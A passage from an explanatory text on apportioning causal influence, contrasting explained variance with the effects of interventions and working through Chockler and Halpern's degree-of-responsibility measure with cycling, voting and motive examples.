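These are predictions about interventions, so a tester could check them by giving bicycles to a random group of Lowford residents. They also depend on how large a change we consider. A campaign in Highbridge that raised the proportion of people who like cycling from 50% to 55% would increase the average rate by 3.6 percentage points, less than the 4 points from giving everyone a bicycle, even though liking cycling accounts for 82% of the variance.

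Northcott makes the same point with invented data on plants. The analysis of variance attributes 36 times as much variation to fertiliser as to breed. But using slightly more of the best fertiliser raises average height by 3 units, while switching entirely to the best breed raises it by 5. A farmer therefore needs to compare the changes that are actually available.

The share of variance explained can also mislead about the size of an effect. Slama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between one model's preferences and its reading accuracy. That would correspond to about 40% of the variance between beneficiaries, even though the model's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

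Northcott thinks we can assign causal strengths in an individual case if we say what we are comparing. He also gives a relative version, which divides the difference a cause makes by the total effect. For a person who likes cycling and owns a bicycle, liking scores 0.8/0.8 = 100%, and so does ownership, because all the cycling would disappear if either were missing. The strengths needn't add up to 100%, since they don't divide the cycling between the two causes.

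The measure depends on choosing a sensible alternative, which is harder for preferences than for bicycles. Someone who stops liking cycling might become indifferent to it or come to hate it, and an indifferent person may still ride when the bus is late. If we remove the commuter's dislike of rain, we also have to decide whether to remove its earlier effects, such as the waterproofs she bought.

### Responsibility for a single outcome

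Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a graded measure for single events. They count the smallest number of other things, k, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. The cause's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of her voters has a responsibility of 1, because she would have lost if any one of them had changed sides. If she wins 11–0, five other voters have to change sides before a single vote can decide the result, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

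If someone does not cycle because she neither likes it nor owns a bicycle, coming to like it would lead her to cycle only if she also got a bicycle. So k is 1, and not liking cycling has a responsibility of 1/2, as does not owning a bicycle. If she likes cycling but has no bicycle, not owning one has a responsibility of 1. For someone who does cycle, liking it and owning a bicycle each have a responsibility of 1, because both are necessary.

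This measure suits cases in which more than one motive would have been enough. Suppose Hans visits his grandmother today out of both fondness and a wish for the inheritance, and either motive alone would have led him to go. He would still have gone if one of them had been missing, so checking only what would have happened without each motive would wrongly suggest that neither was a cause. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each a responsibility of 1/2. If one motive had led him to leave before the other could have any effect, only the first would have been a cause, with a responsibility of 1/2, and the other would have a responsibility of zero. Chockler and Halpern treat the case of two children throwing stones at a bottle in the same way when one child's stone arrives first.

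Degrees of responsibility depend on how the modeller divides the situation, because every change counts as one step. If the person who neither likes cycling nor owns a bicycle also has no helmet, and won't ride without one, her not liking cycling has a responsibility of 1/3 instead of 1/2. A modeller who treats the bicycle and helmet as a single variable, "equipment", gets 1/2 again. The measure also doesn't account for how difficult each change would be, so buying a helmet counts as much as overcoming a lifelong dislike of cycling.

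Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people assign responsibility. This supports using it to estimate how much credit or blame people would give a motive, but it does not show that Hans's fondness produced half of his visit.

### Stating a share that others can test

A tester reporting how much a preference matters has to name both the population and the range of situations. Liking cycling accounts for 82% of the variance in one town and 5% in another. If the towns' residents cycled only in dry weather, a figure from a dry June would not apply to a wet November.

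The behaviour also needs a precise description. In Highbridge, liking accounts for 82% of the variance in people's long-run cycling rates, but only 56% of the variance in whether a person cycles on a particular morning. Even keen cyclists with bicycles take the bus on one morning in five, and these lapses largely average out over a year.

Finally, the tester has to state what would be different, and by how much, if the preference had less influence or none. "Preferences account for 82% of cycling" does not tell us what to expect. A tester might instead claim that if every adult in Highbridge came to like cycling and nothing else changed, the average rate of cycling to work on dry weekdays would rise from 36% to 72%. That claim would be wrong if bicycle owners who had come to like cycling rode on only 40% of mornings.
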